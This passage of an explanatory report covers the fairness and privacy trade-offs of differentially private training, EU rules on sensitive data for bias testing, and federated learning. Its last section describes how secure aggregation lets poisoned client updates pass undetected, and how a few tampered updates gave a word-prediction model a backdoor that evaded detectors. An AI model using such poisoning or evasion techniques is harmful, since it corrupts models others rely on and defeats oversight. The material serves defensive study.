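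where m_k of the group's b_k examples exceed the base limit, and m of the b examples in the whole batch do. Suppose C₀ is 1 and 40% of all gradients exceed it, but 80% of the 8s' gradients do and only 20% of the 2s'. The 8s then get a limit of 3 and the 2s a limit of 1.5. The program scales the main noise to the highest limit, so that it can mask any example. The noisy counts use only about 0.01 of the privacy budget.

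The table gives the accuracy that each group lost compared with an ordinary model:

| Dataset and group | Loss with DP-SGD | Loss with DPSGD-F |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 8 (500 images) | 68.1 points | 4.3 points |
| MNIST, digit 2 (5,958 images) | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Adult, men (30,527) | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| Adult, women (14,695) | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Dutch census, men (30,273) | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Dutch census, women (30,147) | 4.7 | 0.9 |
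| Dutch census, men (30,000) | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Dutch census, women (10,000) | 24.0 | 4.4 |

Removing two-thirds of the women from the Dutch data shifted the disparate impact from men to women. DPSGD-F reduced the disparate impact in both the original and the reduced data. Simply giving small groups more weight worked much less well. On the digits, it equalised the losses at 15 points each, which more than doubled the loss for the 2s. On the reduced Dutch data, it overcorrected, so that women gained 2.5 points and men lost 14.

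DPSGD-F's advantage comes partly from having higher clipping limits. Xu and colleagues also tested standard DP-SGD with higher uniform limits, and at C = 5 the accuracy loss on the 8s fell from 68 points to 11, while the loss on the 2s fell to 1.5. Most of the original damage therefore came from a clipping limit that was too low for this task, which supports the case for tuning. But the remaining gap of 9.5 points between the two digits was still much larger than the 1.5 points under DPSGD-F.

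The method also distributes privacy unequally. The noise is large enough to protect the group with the highest limit, so it hides members of the other groups even better. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, a group with half the highest limit gets half the ε. Everyone gets at least the advertised guarantee, but the groups with the longest gradients, often the small ones, get no more than that. The developer also has to know each person's group during training.

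Another option is to penalise unfair predictions directly. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reproduces results by Pannekoek and Spigler on the Adult data at ε = 0.1. Their private neural network was 84.0% accurate, and the groups' rates of favourable predictions differed by 13.6 points. Adding a fairness constraint cut the difference to 4.8 points and accuracy to 83.0%. However, this mostly addresses a problem that DP did not cause, because the non-private network already had a difference of 13.1 points.

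### Scaling every gradient by the same factor

DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a method from Esipova and colleagues, does not require group labels. Standard clipping shortens only the gradients that exceed the limit, which turns the update away from groups with long gradients. DPSGD-Global-Adapt shrinks all gradients by the same factor to fit below a threshold, which it adjusts during training.

In the earlier example with digits, gradients of length 12 from the 8s and length 3 from the 2s added up to 28 and 84, and clipping to length 1 reduced these sums to 2.3 and 28. Dividing every gradient by 12 instead gives 2.3 and 7. This uniform scaling avoids the distortion from clipping, because the 8s still have one-third as much influence as the 2s and the update keeps its direction. But it doesn't protect a small group's signal from noise. The 8s' signal is no stronger than with clipping, and the 2s' signal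 is four times weaker relative to the noise.

Esipova and colleagues reported that their method improved accuracy and narrowed the gaps on four datasets, but they used one fixed combination of settings. Demelius and colleagues repeated the comparison across a full range of settings. The method beat standard DP-SGD under most settings on Adult, CelebA and the employment data, made little difference on Compas, and occasionally widened the gap on MNIST. When they tuned both methods, the new one significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of the six datasets. The gap fell from 9.3 points to 8.0 on CelebA and from 36.3 to 25.6 on MNIST, compared with 5.4 and 8.8 respectively for ordinary models. The method rarely made results worse, so it is a reasonable default, but much of the gap remains.

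*SoftAdaClip* (2025) proposes another variant of clipping, which replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth function, tanh, and combines it with a limit that adapts during training. It is motivated by medical data, where rare conditions and small patient groups are common and where, according to the paper, researchers still know little about how private training affects fairness.

### Starting from a model trained on public data

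All the models above learned everything from private data. A developer can instead pretrain a model on public data without DP and then use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which the model learns its particular task. Because the model already has many useful features by then, it needs to learn less from each private record.

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, tested this on chest X-rays. They pretrained a network with 72 million parameters on 14 million ordinary photographs from ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned it to detect medical findings in two collections of X-rays, CheXpert (224,000 images) and MIMIC-CXR (377,000). They used much larger batches than usual, tuned the noise carefully and averaged the model's parameters across training steps. They also avoided batch normalisation, a common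 component of image models that is incompatible with DP-SGD.

| AUC | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 90.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 81.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% |

The best published models without DP reached 93.0% and 84.0%, but they used more elaborate methods. On ImageNet itself, a larger network pretrained on four billion images reached 88.5% accuracy at ε = 8, only 1.4 points less than without DP.

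To measure fairness, Berrada and colleagues divided the patients in MIMIC-CXR by combinations of age, sex and race. For each subgroup, they subtracted its AUC from the AUC for all patients, and averaged the result over 20 training runs. The private models at ε = 8 had about the same disparities as the ordinary ones. Differences between private and ordinary models varied more for small subgroups, but averaged close to zero at every size. They report similar results for CheXpert, for smaller values of ε, and for models trained from scratch on smaller datasets from earlier studies. They suggest that the large disparities in earlier work are not inherent to private models, especially those nearly as accurate as ordinary ones.

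This is the strongest evidence that private training can avoid a disparate impact on a realistic task. But a private model can still have a disparate impact when its overall accuracy is close to an ordinary model's. In Demelius and colleagues' tests on CelebA, the tuned private model's accuracy was within 2 points of the ordinary model's, and its accuracy gap was still 70% larger. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients and doesn't account for where a hospital sets the cut-off for a diagnosis, so a model can have the same AUC for two groups but miss more sick people in one of them. Berrada and colleagues advise developers to check several fairness measures on their own application, and warn that the results may hold only for subgroups above some minimum size. The privacy guarantee covers only the X-rays, so it doesn't protect people in the pretraining photographs.

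### When the public data are a poor match

Xu and Chen examine what happens when the public and private data differ. In their theory of a small network, pretraining on public data lowers the loss at the start of fine-tuning, so the network needs fewer private steps and therefore less noise for the same privacy guarantee. They model the mismatch between the datasets as a rotation of the features by an angle θ. The pretrained network's response to the correct feature is proportional to cos θ, so it falls to 71% of its unrotated value at 45 degrees and 38% at 67.5 degrees, and the starting loss rises as a result. Pretraining can be worse than no pretraining if the starting loss exceeds that of an untrained network.

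They tested the idea by pretraining on upright images and fine-tuning privately on rotated ones, with these accuracies on the rotated test images:

| Rotation | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

In a separate test, a small network trained privately on CIFAR-10 from scratch reached 58% accuracy, higher than the pretrained network's accuracy on images rotated by 45 degrees. The comparison is not quite fair, because the rotated images came from the smaller test set, which left less data for fine-tuning. Xu and Chen do not report the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on the rotated images, so the figures do not isolate the effect of DP.

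The X-ray results seem to contradict this theory, since X-rays look very unlike photographs of everyday objects. One likely explanation is that a large network trained on 14 million varied images learns shapes and textures that are useful for almost any image task, unlike a small network trained on one narrow dataset. The theory's starting loss depends on how well the learned features fit the new task, and how different two sets of images look to a person may not predict that fit well.

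The argument extends to gaps between groups, although neither the theorem nor the rotation test measures them. If public data represent one group's features better than another's, the model starts out worse on the second group and has to learn more about it in the noisy private stage. Xu and Chen note that over 45% of the images in ImageNet come from the United States, and only 3% from China and India together. Researchers could test this by measuring each group's similarity to the public data and comparing it with the accuracy that the group loses to DP.

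### Language models

There is much less evidence for large language models. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) studies VaultGemma, which it describes as the only public language model pretrained with DP-SGD, and compares it with two ordinary models from the same developer, Google. Gemma-3-1B has the same number of parameters as VaultGemma but is from a later generation, while Gemma-2-2B is from the same generation but has twice as many parameters.

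The first set of tests used pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, so 50 is neutral.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, filling in a word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
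| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias, grammar does not settle the pronoun | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, grammar settles the pronoun | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

VaultGemma had the lowest score on the first four. In the WinoBias tests, a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to in a sentence about people's occupations. VaultGemma was almost neutral when the models had to rely on associations between gender and occupation, but scored about the same as the others when grammar determined the answer. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise weaken the associations between groups and stereotypes that a model would otherwise memorise.

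The advantage did not carry over consistently to text that the models wrote. The researchers gave each model thousands of openings that mentioned men, women, Black people or white people, and used automatic classifiers to rate the continuations. VaultGemma had the smallest gap between groups in three of four comparisons of "regard" (how favourably a text portrays a group), but in none of the four comparisons of sentiment. On one of the two sets of openings, 2% to 4% of its continuations were toxic, compared with 3% to 6% for the other models, and it had the lowest rate for every group. On the other set, all three models wrote so little toxic text that the comparison has little value.

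The last two kinds of test showed almost nothing. Tenorio and colleagues described people's records in words and asked the models to predict income, reoffending or credit risk. Accuracy was often near the 50% expected from guessing, and on the reoffending data the models gave everyone the same answer. On a multiple-choice test of bias, VaultGemma got 31% to 36% of the clear-cut questions right, where guessing would give 33%. A model that guesses shows no preference for stereotypes, so its neutral scores are not evidence of fairness.

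The study tested only one private model, so it cannot show that DP caused even the clearest result. VaultGemma differs from Gemma-3-1B in its training data and design, and from Gemma-2-2B in size, and it is weaker than both. On the four sentence tests where the scores differed clearly, stereotyping increased from VaultGemma to Gemma-3-1B to Gemma-2-2B. On both StereoSet tests, the ability to tell a meaningful sentence from an irrelevant one increased in the same order. Weaker models may absorb fewer stereotypes, whether DP or a smaller training run made them weak. Separating these explanations would require a version of VaultGemma trained on the same data without DP, a second ordinary model stopped early at VaultGemma's level of ability, and several runs of each.

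Tenorio and colleagues also did not test whether VaultGemma loses more ability in rare dialects or subjects than in common ones, a pattern the experiments on image models would suggest. A model can avoid stereotypes about a group and still understand that group's dialect badly or know less about its history. All three models were also base models, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. That training could change the result. In a 2024 study by Srivastava and colleagues, which Tenorio and colleagues cite, DP during fine-tuning increased stereotyped output.

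### When to expect a gap

A large fall in overall accuracy is the most useful warning sign of a wider accuracy gap. In Demelius and colleagues' experiments, the tuned private model lost 5.9 points of overall accuracy on MNIST, and its accuracy gap grew by 27 points. On CelebA, it lost 1.7 points and the gap grew by 3.9. On Adult and the employment data, overall accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points and the gap changed by half a point or less.

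The bar exam data are an exception. With reused settings, DP lowered accuracy there by 3.5 points, but the gap between women and men grew only from 2.0 points to 2.2. Women made up 44% of the records, and 80% of each sex had passed, so the model's task was much the same for both groups. A loss of accuracy is more likely to be uneven when one group is much smaller than the other, is harder to classify, or has a different mix of outcomes.

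Good training practice lowers the risk by reducing the overall loss. The developer can tune the private model itself, avoid a very low clipping limit, use large batches and start from a broadly pretrained model. A gap is likely to remain where these steps cannot reach:

- **The group has only a handful of records and ε is small.** The DP guarantee itself then limits what any method can learn about that group from the private data. Public data can help only if they contain the missing information.
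- **No suitable public data exist.** Training then has to start from scratch, or from a model whose features fit some groups badly.
- **The developer trains on private synthetic data instead.** *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites work in which synthetic records made under DP preserved overall accuracy but often worsened fairness for minority groups.

Each group's error rates need checking even when a private model matches an ordinary one in overall accuracy, as the employment data show. For small groups, the check should cover several training runs, because the noise alone can make a single run look much better or worse than the average.

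## Can a developer find and correct unfairness without collecting sensitive data?

Suppose a model assesses 5,050 people, 50 of whom have a disability. It correctly assesses 4,800 of the 5,000 people without a disability, but only 25 of the 50 with one. Its overall accuracy of 95.5% doesn't show that it is wrong about half of the disabled people. To find the accuracy gap, the developer has to know which records belong to disabled people.

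Demographic parity and equalised odds also require group labels, because they compare groups. Ferry and colleagues describe an alternative, individual fairness, which requires the model to treat similar people similarly. It does not need group labels, but somebody has to define "similar", and a definition that relies on postcode or work history may build in the disadvantage the developer is looking for.

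Developers often lack the demographic data they need to test for unfairness. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus et al., 2020) reports interviews with 38 people who worked on or close to algorithmic fairness. Some had no access to personal data, while others had a legal duty to collect demographic data and test for discrimination. The interviews also raised questions that better access to data would not settle, such as how to define social groups, what meaningful consent requires, and whether a private company should guess anyone's demographics. A sample of this size can identify obstacles but not show how common each one is.

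### What EU law allows

In the EU, the main obstacle is Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which bans processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists them as race and ethnicity, political views, religious and philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometrics used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer can compare women with men under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Comparing ethnic groups, or people with and without a disability, requires an exception.

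Explicit consent is one exception, but people who agree to disclose their ethnicity may differ from those who refuse. Another, Article 9(2)(g), covers processing that serves a substantial public interest and has a basis in law. The EU's AI Act supplied that basis in Article 10(5), but only for providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

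Article 4a keeps the old conditions. The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and all of the following must hold:

- **Necessity:** other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- **Technical protection:** the developer limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
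- **Access:** the developer strictly controls and documents access, and only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
- **No sharing:** no other party receives or accesses the data.
- **Deletion:** the developer deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
- **Records:** the developer's processing records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

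The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may use it only if the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a allows these organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so, but only from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the AI Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

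The deletion rule protects people, but a developer who corrects a bias and then deletes the labels cannot use them to check the next version of the model.

A separate Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a proposed Article 9(2)(k), an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October, with negotiations with the European Parliament still to come. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as plans. So as of December 2026, developers who want sensitive data for bias testing can rely on Article 4a, while Article 9 is unchanged.

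### Guessing the labels

The law permits the use of sensitive data only when other data is not enough, so a developer has to consider the alternatives first. One is to infer group membership from a proxy, for example by guessing ethnicity from surname and postcode. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which usually makes the gap between them look smaller than it is.

Take 9,000 people in group A, for whom a model has a 10% error rate, and 1,000 in group B, for whom it has a 30% error rate. The proxy recognises 80% of group B but also assigns 5% of group A to it. The people it labels B are then 800 real members and 450 others, with a combined error rate of 22.8%. Those it labels A have an error rate of 10.5%. The developer measures a gap of about 12 points instead of 20. If the proxy's mistakes have nothing to do with the model's mistakes,

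$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap}\times(p-q)$$

where p is the share of people labelled B who belong to B (64% here) and q is the share of people labelled A who belong to B (2.3%). A developer who knows p and q can divide by their difference, 0.617, and recover the true gap.

However, the proxy's mistakes may well be related to the model's. The members of B whom the proxy misses may have surnames and addresses typical of group A, and the model may treat them much as it treats group A. Suppose its error rate is 10% for these members and 35% for those the proxy finds, so that the average for B is still 30%. The measured gap is now 16 points, and the same correction raises it to 26, which is too high. Checking for this requires true labels for at least a sample of people. Some attributes, including many disabilities, have no obvious proxy at all. A guess about a named person's ethnicity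 is also personal data about ethnicity, so guessing does not clearly avoid Article 9.

### Leaving the labels with someone else

A third party, such as a statistics office or a charity, could hold the group labels instead. The developer would send it the model's predictions and the correct answers, and receive only an error rate for each group. The third party would still learn what the model predicted about each person. If the developer already holds the labels, Article 4a's ban on sharing seems to rule out sending them to an outside auditor.

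Encryption can ensure that no single organisation needs to see the labels. In one method, each person's device records their label as 1 if they belong to the group and 0 if they do not. It splits this value into two random numbers that add up to it, such as 7,341 and −7,340 for a value of 1, and sends one to each of two organisations. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a large number, so that neither part reveals anything alone.) The developer tells both organisations which people the model got wrong. Each organisation adds up its numbers for those people, and the sum of the two totals is the number of group members among them. Doing the same for everyone gives the group's size. The group's error rate is the first result divided by the second.

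This method fails if the two organisations pool their numbers, and its exact answers can expose people. A developer who submits a list of one person learns that person's label. Even in ordinary reports, if an audit finds 15 errors among 50 group members, and then 14 among 49 after one customer leaves, the developer can tell that the customer belonged to the group and that the model misjudged them. An audit therefore needs a minimum list size and some noise in its answers. Encryption is better regarded as one of the privacy measures Article 4a requires than as a way around the law, since the system still processes data about identifiable people.

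These audits are more useful for finding unfairness than for correcting it. A developer can use the error rates to choose the fairest of several models. But reweighting the training data, or giving each group its own clipping limit, requires a group label for every training example.

### Adding noise to group statistics

DP can protect the published error rates. Ferry and colleagues describe the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise in proportion to the most that one person can change a result. One person can change an error count by at most 1, so the noise has a scale of 1/ε and falls within about 3/ε of zero 95% of the time.

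The table applies this to a group of 50 and a group of 5,000, each with a true error rate of 20%. The group sizes are public, and the auditor adds noise to the number of errors. The last row shows the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people, with no noise added.

| | Group of 50 | Group of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True number of errors | 10 | 1,000 |
| 95% margin from noise at ε = 1 | ±6 points | ±0.06 points |
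| 95% margin from noise at ε = 0.1 | ±60 points | ±0.6 points |
| 95% margin from sampling alone | ±11 points | ±1.1 points |

At ε = 0.1, the published rate for the small group could be anything from 0% to 80%, while the rate for the large group would stay between 19.4% and 20.6%. At ε = 1, the noise adds less uncertainty than the small group's size already does. A single audit with a moderate privacy budget is therefore practical even for quite small groups. However, each repeat uses more of the budget, and under simple accounting, twelve monthly audits at ε = 1 use a total of 12.

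People who trust nobody with their true label can randomise it themselves, using the same coin flips as in the drug survey (ε ≈ 1.1). This adds far more noise, because every answer contains some. If the model got 2,000 people wrong, including 10 from the small group and 1,000 from the large one, the estimate for each group would have a margin of error of about ±76 people. That margin is 1.5 percentage points of the large group's error rate, but it is more than the total number of people in the small group.

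### How corrections change the risk of exposure

When a developer obtains the labels and uses them to correct a model, the correction may change how much the model reveals about the people it is meant to help. Chang and Shokri found in 2021 that fairness algorithms can widen differences in privacy leakage between groups, as Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*.

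A broader test in July 2026 gave mixed results. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov and colleagues applied five fairness methods to decision trees, random forests and neural networks, using six real datasets and a synthetic one. They ran three membership inference attacks and measured, for each group, how often each attack correctly identified whether a record was in the training data.

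| Fairness method | What it does | Effect on the attacks' success |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome | Modest but steady reductions |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Imposes a fairness constraint during training | Largest reductions for random forests, poor results for the other models |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters the inputs to weaken their link with the sensitive attribute | Sometimes lower, sometimes higher |
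| Synthetic data | Adds artificial records to balance outcomes | Depends on the dataset |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Adjusts the finished model's outputs | Close to guessing, but with unpredictable losses of accuracy |

The smallest groups remained the most exposed whichever method the researchers used. According to their theory, which makes simplifying assumptions, this happens because one record's influence on the model's predictions for its group is proportional to 1/n, where n is the group's size. A record in a group of 50 then has 100 times as much influence as one in a group of 5,000, so its presence is easier to detect. Two of the attacks probably exaggerate the pattern, because they use whichever cut-off works best on the records they are tested on, and chance inflates their measured success more in small groups. But the third attack, which does not set its cut-off this way, produced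 the same pattern.

Adding differential privacy (DP) brought the attacks close to random guessing for nearly every group, but its effect on accuracy varied widely between groups. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, a random forest with DP lost 40 points of accuracy on younger customers with the favourable outcome and 35 points on older ones. Among customers without that outcome, it gained 4 points on younger customers and 2 on older ones. Most fairness scores improved under DP, but Suleymanov and colleagues attribute this largely to the loss of accuracy, as with the untuned Compas model.

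### Weaker privacy for the groups with worse accuracy

DP-SGD is reported with a single ε for all examples, calculated as if every example's gradient always reached the clipping limit. Many examples have shorter gradients and leak less. Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tracked gradient lengths during training to estimate a separate ε for each example. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the estimates ranged from 1.0 to 7.8.

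The examples that the model fitted worst had the highest ε. The average ε was 44.2% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest accuracy. When a model classified gender in UTKFace, a set of face photographs, the average ε was 35.1% higher for Asian people, who had the lowest accuracy, than for Indian people, who had the highest. Group size does not fully explain this, since the dataset has only about 2,800 images of Indian people, compared with 7,000 of white people. Everyone still received at least the advertised guarantee, but some groups got more extra protection than others. Membership inference attacks confirmed that these differences in protection correspond to differences in actual risk.

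Yu and colleagues conclude that giving poorly served groups more weight would widen the privacy gap. That seems to contradict the 2026 results, in which reweighting usually lowered the risk a little. More weight makes an example's gradient longer, which raises its ε, but the gradients shrink again if the model then learns the group better. Which effect is larger may depend on the data and the model. Yu and colleagues did not test their prediction, and the 2026 measurements of reweighting alone came from models without DP, so neither shows what happens under DP-SGD.

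Each person's ε is sensitive because it depends on private data. A developer can safely tell each person their own value, or publish statistics with noise added. For 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Yu and colleagues published an average ε of 0.681 using a privacy budget of only ε = 0.1. The true average was 0.686.

### Evening out the privacy risk

Yang and colleagues tried to narrow these differences with a method called DP-SGD-S. During training, it estimates how much each group contributes to the model's updates. It then lowers the clipping limit for groups that contribute a lot, so that the model memorises less about them, and raises the limit for the others.

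To measure the risk, they trained models with and without each record and checked how often an attacker could tell which was which. They scored the risk as twice the attacker's accuracy minus 100%, so that guessing scores zero. The table shows the difference between the most and least exposed groups, with DP at ε = 10:

| Dataset | Risk gap: no DP | Risk gap: DP-SGD | Risk gap: DP-SGD-S | Accuracy: DP-SGD | Accuracy: DP-SGD-S |
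|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.92 points | 3.54 | 2.92 | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| UTKFace | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| Law school records | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| Adult income data | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 84.9% | 84.9% |

DP-SGD-S narrowed the gap on all four datasets. It lowered accuracy by about 2 points on the images and hardly at all on the tables of personal records, where the gap was already below 1 point. In over 90% of cases it did not raise the risk for the groups that had been safer to begin with, so it rarely narrowed the gap by making them less safe.

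DP-SGD-S conflicts with DPSGD-F, one of the remedies for unequal accuracy. DPSGD-F raises the clipping limit for groups with long gradients, whereas DP-SGD-S tends to lower it for the same groups. Yang and colleagues report that their method neither worsened nor repaired unfair outcomes.

DP-SGD-S also requires each person's group during training, so even equalising privacy takes sensitive data. To use that data in the EU, a developer would have to argue that unequal leakage is a bias likely to harm fundamental rights. The argument is plausible because protection of personal data is one of those rights, but Article 4a does not address this case.

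## Can a server that cannot see individual updates detect poisoning?

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so it hides poisoned updates along with honest ones. Researchers have found ways to catch some poisoned updates, mainly unusually large ones, without exposing the rest. An attacker who sends ordinary-looking updates over many rounds is much harder to stop, but needs to control many more clients.

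### Why hide updates at all?

Federated learning avoids a central store of messages or medical records that staff could read or thieves could steal. But the updates can still leak data, as the list of changed parameters did in the keyboard example.

The values in an update can even reveal the training data. When a linear classifier trains on one record, the gradient for each weight is the matching input multiplied by the model's error, and the gradient for the constant term is the error alone. If the we
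gradients are 20 and 15 and the constant term's gradient is 0.5, dividing the weight gradients by 0.5 gives the original inputs, 40 and 30. Updates from large networks and many records are harder to reverse, but *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites several attacks that reconstructed sensitive training data from clients' gradients.

### How the masks cancel

In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues proposed, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds it to their update and the other subtracts it. Leaving aside an extra mask for clients that lose their connection, client u sends

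$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

where x_u is the client's update and s_{u,v} is the mask that clients u and v share. "Mod R" means that the numbers wrap round at R, as hours do on a clock.

Suppose R is 100 and three clients have updates of 2, 3 and 40. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 61, clients 1 and 3 share 78, and clients 2 and 3 share 35.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
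|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +61 +78 | 41 |
| 2 | 3 | −61 +35 | 77 |
| 3 | 40 | −78 −35 | 27 |
| Sum (mod 100) | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The server gets the right total, but client 3, whose update is the outlier, now sends the smallest number. Because the masks are random, any other three updates that add up to 45 would be just as likely to produce 41, 77 and 27. Real clients mask every parameter this way, using a short shared seed to generate the long list of masks.

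If client 3 loses its connection, its masks no longer cancel, and the server gets 18 instead of 5. Clients therefore give each other pieces of their secret keys in advance. If enough of the remaining clients contribute their pieces, the server can work out the leftover masks and remove them. The extra mask protects a client whose message was only late, because without that mask the server could unmask the message when it arrived.

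### What detection needs

Most defences against poisoning compare updates with each other. Suppose five clients send 2, 3, 4, 5 and 40, and the defence is set to handle at most one attacker. The plain average is 10.8. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 4. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its nearest neighbours (two in this example) and keeps the update with the lowest score. The update of 3 scores 1 + 1 = 2, and the update of 40 scores 35² + 36² = 2,521. Other defences sort updates into clusters, or compare their direction with an update the server computes from trusted data. To exclude an attacker from later rounds, the server also has to identify who sent the suspicious update.

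Masking makes all of these checks impossible. In the three-client example, the honest updates are 1 apart, and client 3's outlier is at least 37 from both. After masking, the honest clients' numbers are 36 apart, and client 3's is only 14 from client 1's. The server can still test the finished model, but ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss a backdoor, and a drop in accuracy does not show which client caused it.

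Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) first stated this conflict clearly in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They pointed out that secure aggregation makes poisoning easier because the server can neither detect anomalous updates nor trace them to a participant. They also showed that clients who tamper with their updates can do far more damage than clients who only corrupt their training data. In a test with 80,000 participants, 8 participants sending tampered updates were enough to give a word-prediction model a backdoor with 50% accuracy, whereas corrupting the training data alone required 400.

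In the same paper, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained poisoned updates to look normal, and these evaded even fairly sophisticated detectors that could see every update. This weakens the case against secure aggregation, because the defence it removes is useful but unreliable.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Many studies of poisoning assume that the attacker controls a large share of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is unrealistic for large deployments. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean controlling 250 million phones. The paper considers 0.1% a realistic maximum for attackers who corrupt data on the device, and 0.01% for attackers who break into the device and alter its updates. Even 0.01% of Gboard's installations would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5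 million at the paper's estimate of $25 each, not including the cost of paying people to modify and run them.

They tested these rates on untargeted poisoning, which aims to lower overall accuracy, with a server that simply averaged the updates:

| Dataset | Accuracy: no attack | Accuracy: poisoned data (0.1% of clients) | Accuracy: poisoned updates (0.01% of clients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
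| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That seems too strong, since their introduction reports that poisoned updates caused losses of 10 points on the handwriting data and 9 on the shopping records. The handwriting figure also conflicts with their results section, which reports losses on the same dataset of about 5 points from poisoned data and 2 points from poisoned updates.

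The result for plain averaging also depends on the number of clients in each round, because a single enlarged update can ruin the model. The server in these tests chose 25 to 50 clients at a time. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, about one in 200 rounds of 50 clients would include an attacker. According to the paper, real systems may use up to 5,000 clients per round. At that size, about two rounds in five would include an attacker.

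Having the server clip every update was a simple defence that worked much better. With clipping, realistic attacks reduced accuracy by less than 1 point on all three datasets. Clipping requires almost no extra computation, but the server must see the updates to clip them, and it cannot trust an attacker's device to do so. Limiting how much data each client may train on also helped against poisoned data. An app could enforce that limit under secure aggregation, unless the attacker had taken control of the app.

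Later work mostly supports the doubts about extreme attack rates. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, retested established attacks under more practical conditions, on images, text and tables. The attacks became less stable and more dependent on the dataset, and several lost their effect or noticeably damaged the model's ordinary performance. One reason is that the server selects clients at random. If it picks 10 of 100 clients in each round, an attacker has to control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four of the 10 almost every time. *XFED* (2026) describes an attack that gets past several defences without coordination between the malicious clients, but the lowest share of malicious clients in its tests on 10,000 clients was 1%, ten times the highest rate that Shejwalkar and colleagues call realistic.

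These low rates do not apply to a small federation. If ten hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a lasting break-in is unlikely because such organisations sign contracts and have professional IT staff, but they did not measure this. Their experiments also leave out backdoors.

Deployed systems also lack defences for reasons other than secure aggregation. Chen and colleagues list nine industrial platforms for federated learning, four of which support secure aggregation. Only two of the nine, IBM's and Alibaba's, include an aggregation method designed to resist poisoning, and IBM's also supports secure aggregation.

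### Comparing groups instead of clients

*SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigns clients to subgroups in each round and lets the server compare the rough size of each subgroup's sum. The server sees only the leading digits, so if three sums were 12, 14 and 57, it might see 1, 1 and 5. A subgroup that contains a greatly enlarged update stands out, and the server excludes that subgroup from the total. Because nobody can predict the subgroups before the clients upload their updates, attackers cannot spread themselves evenly across them, and a curious server cannot surround one client with accomplices to isolate its update.

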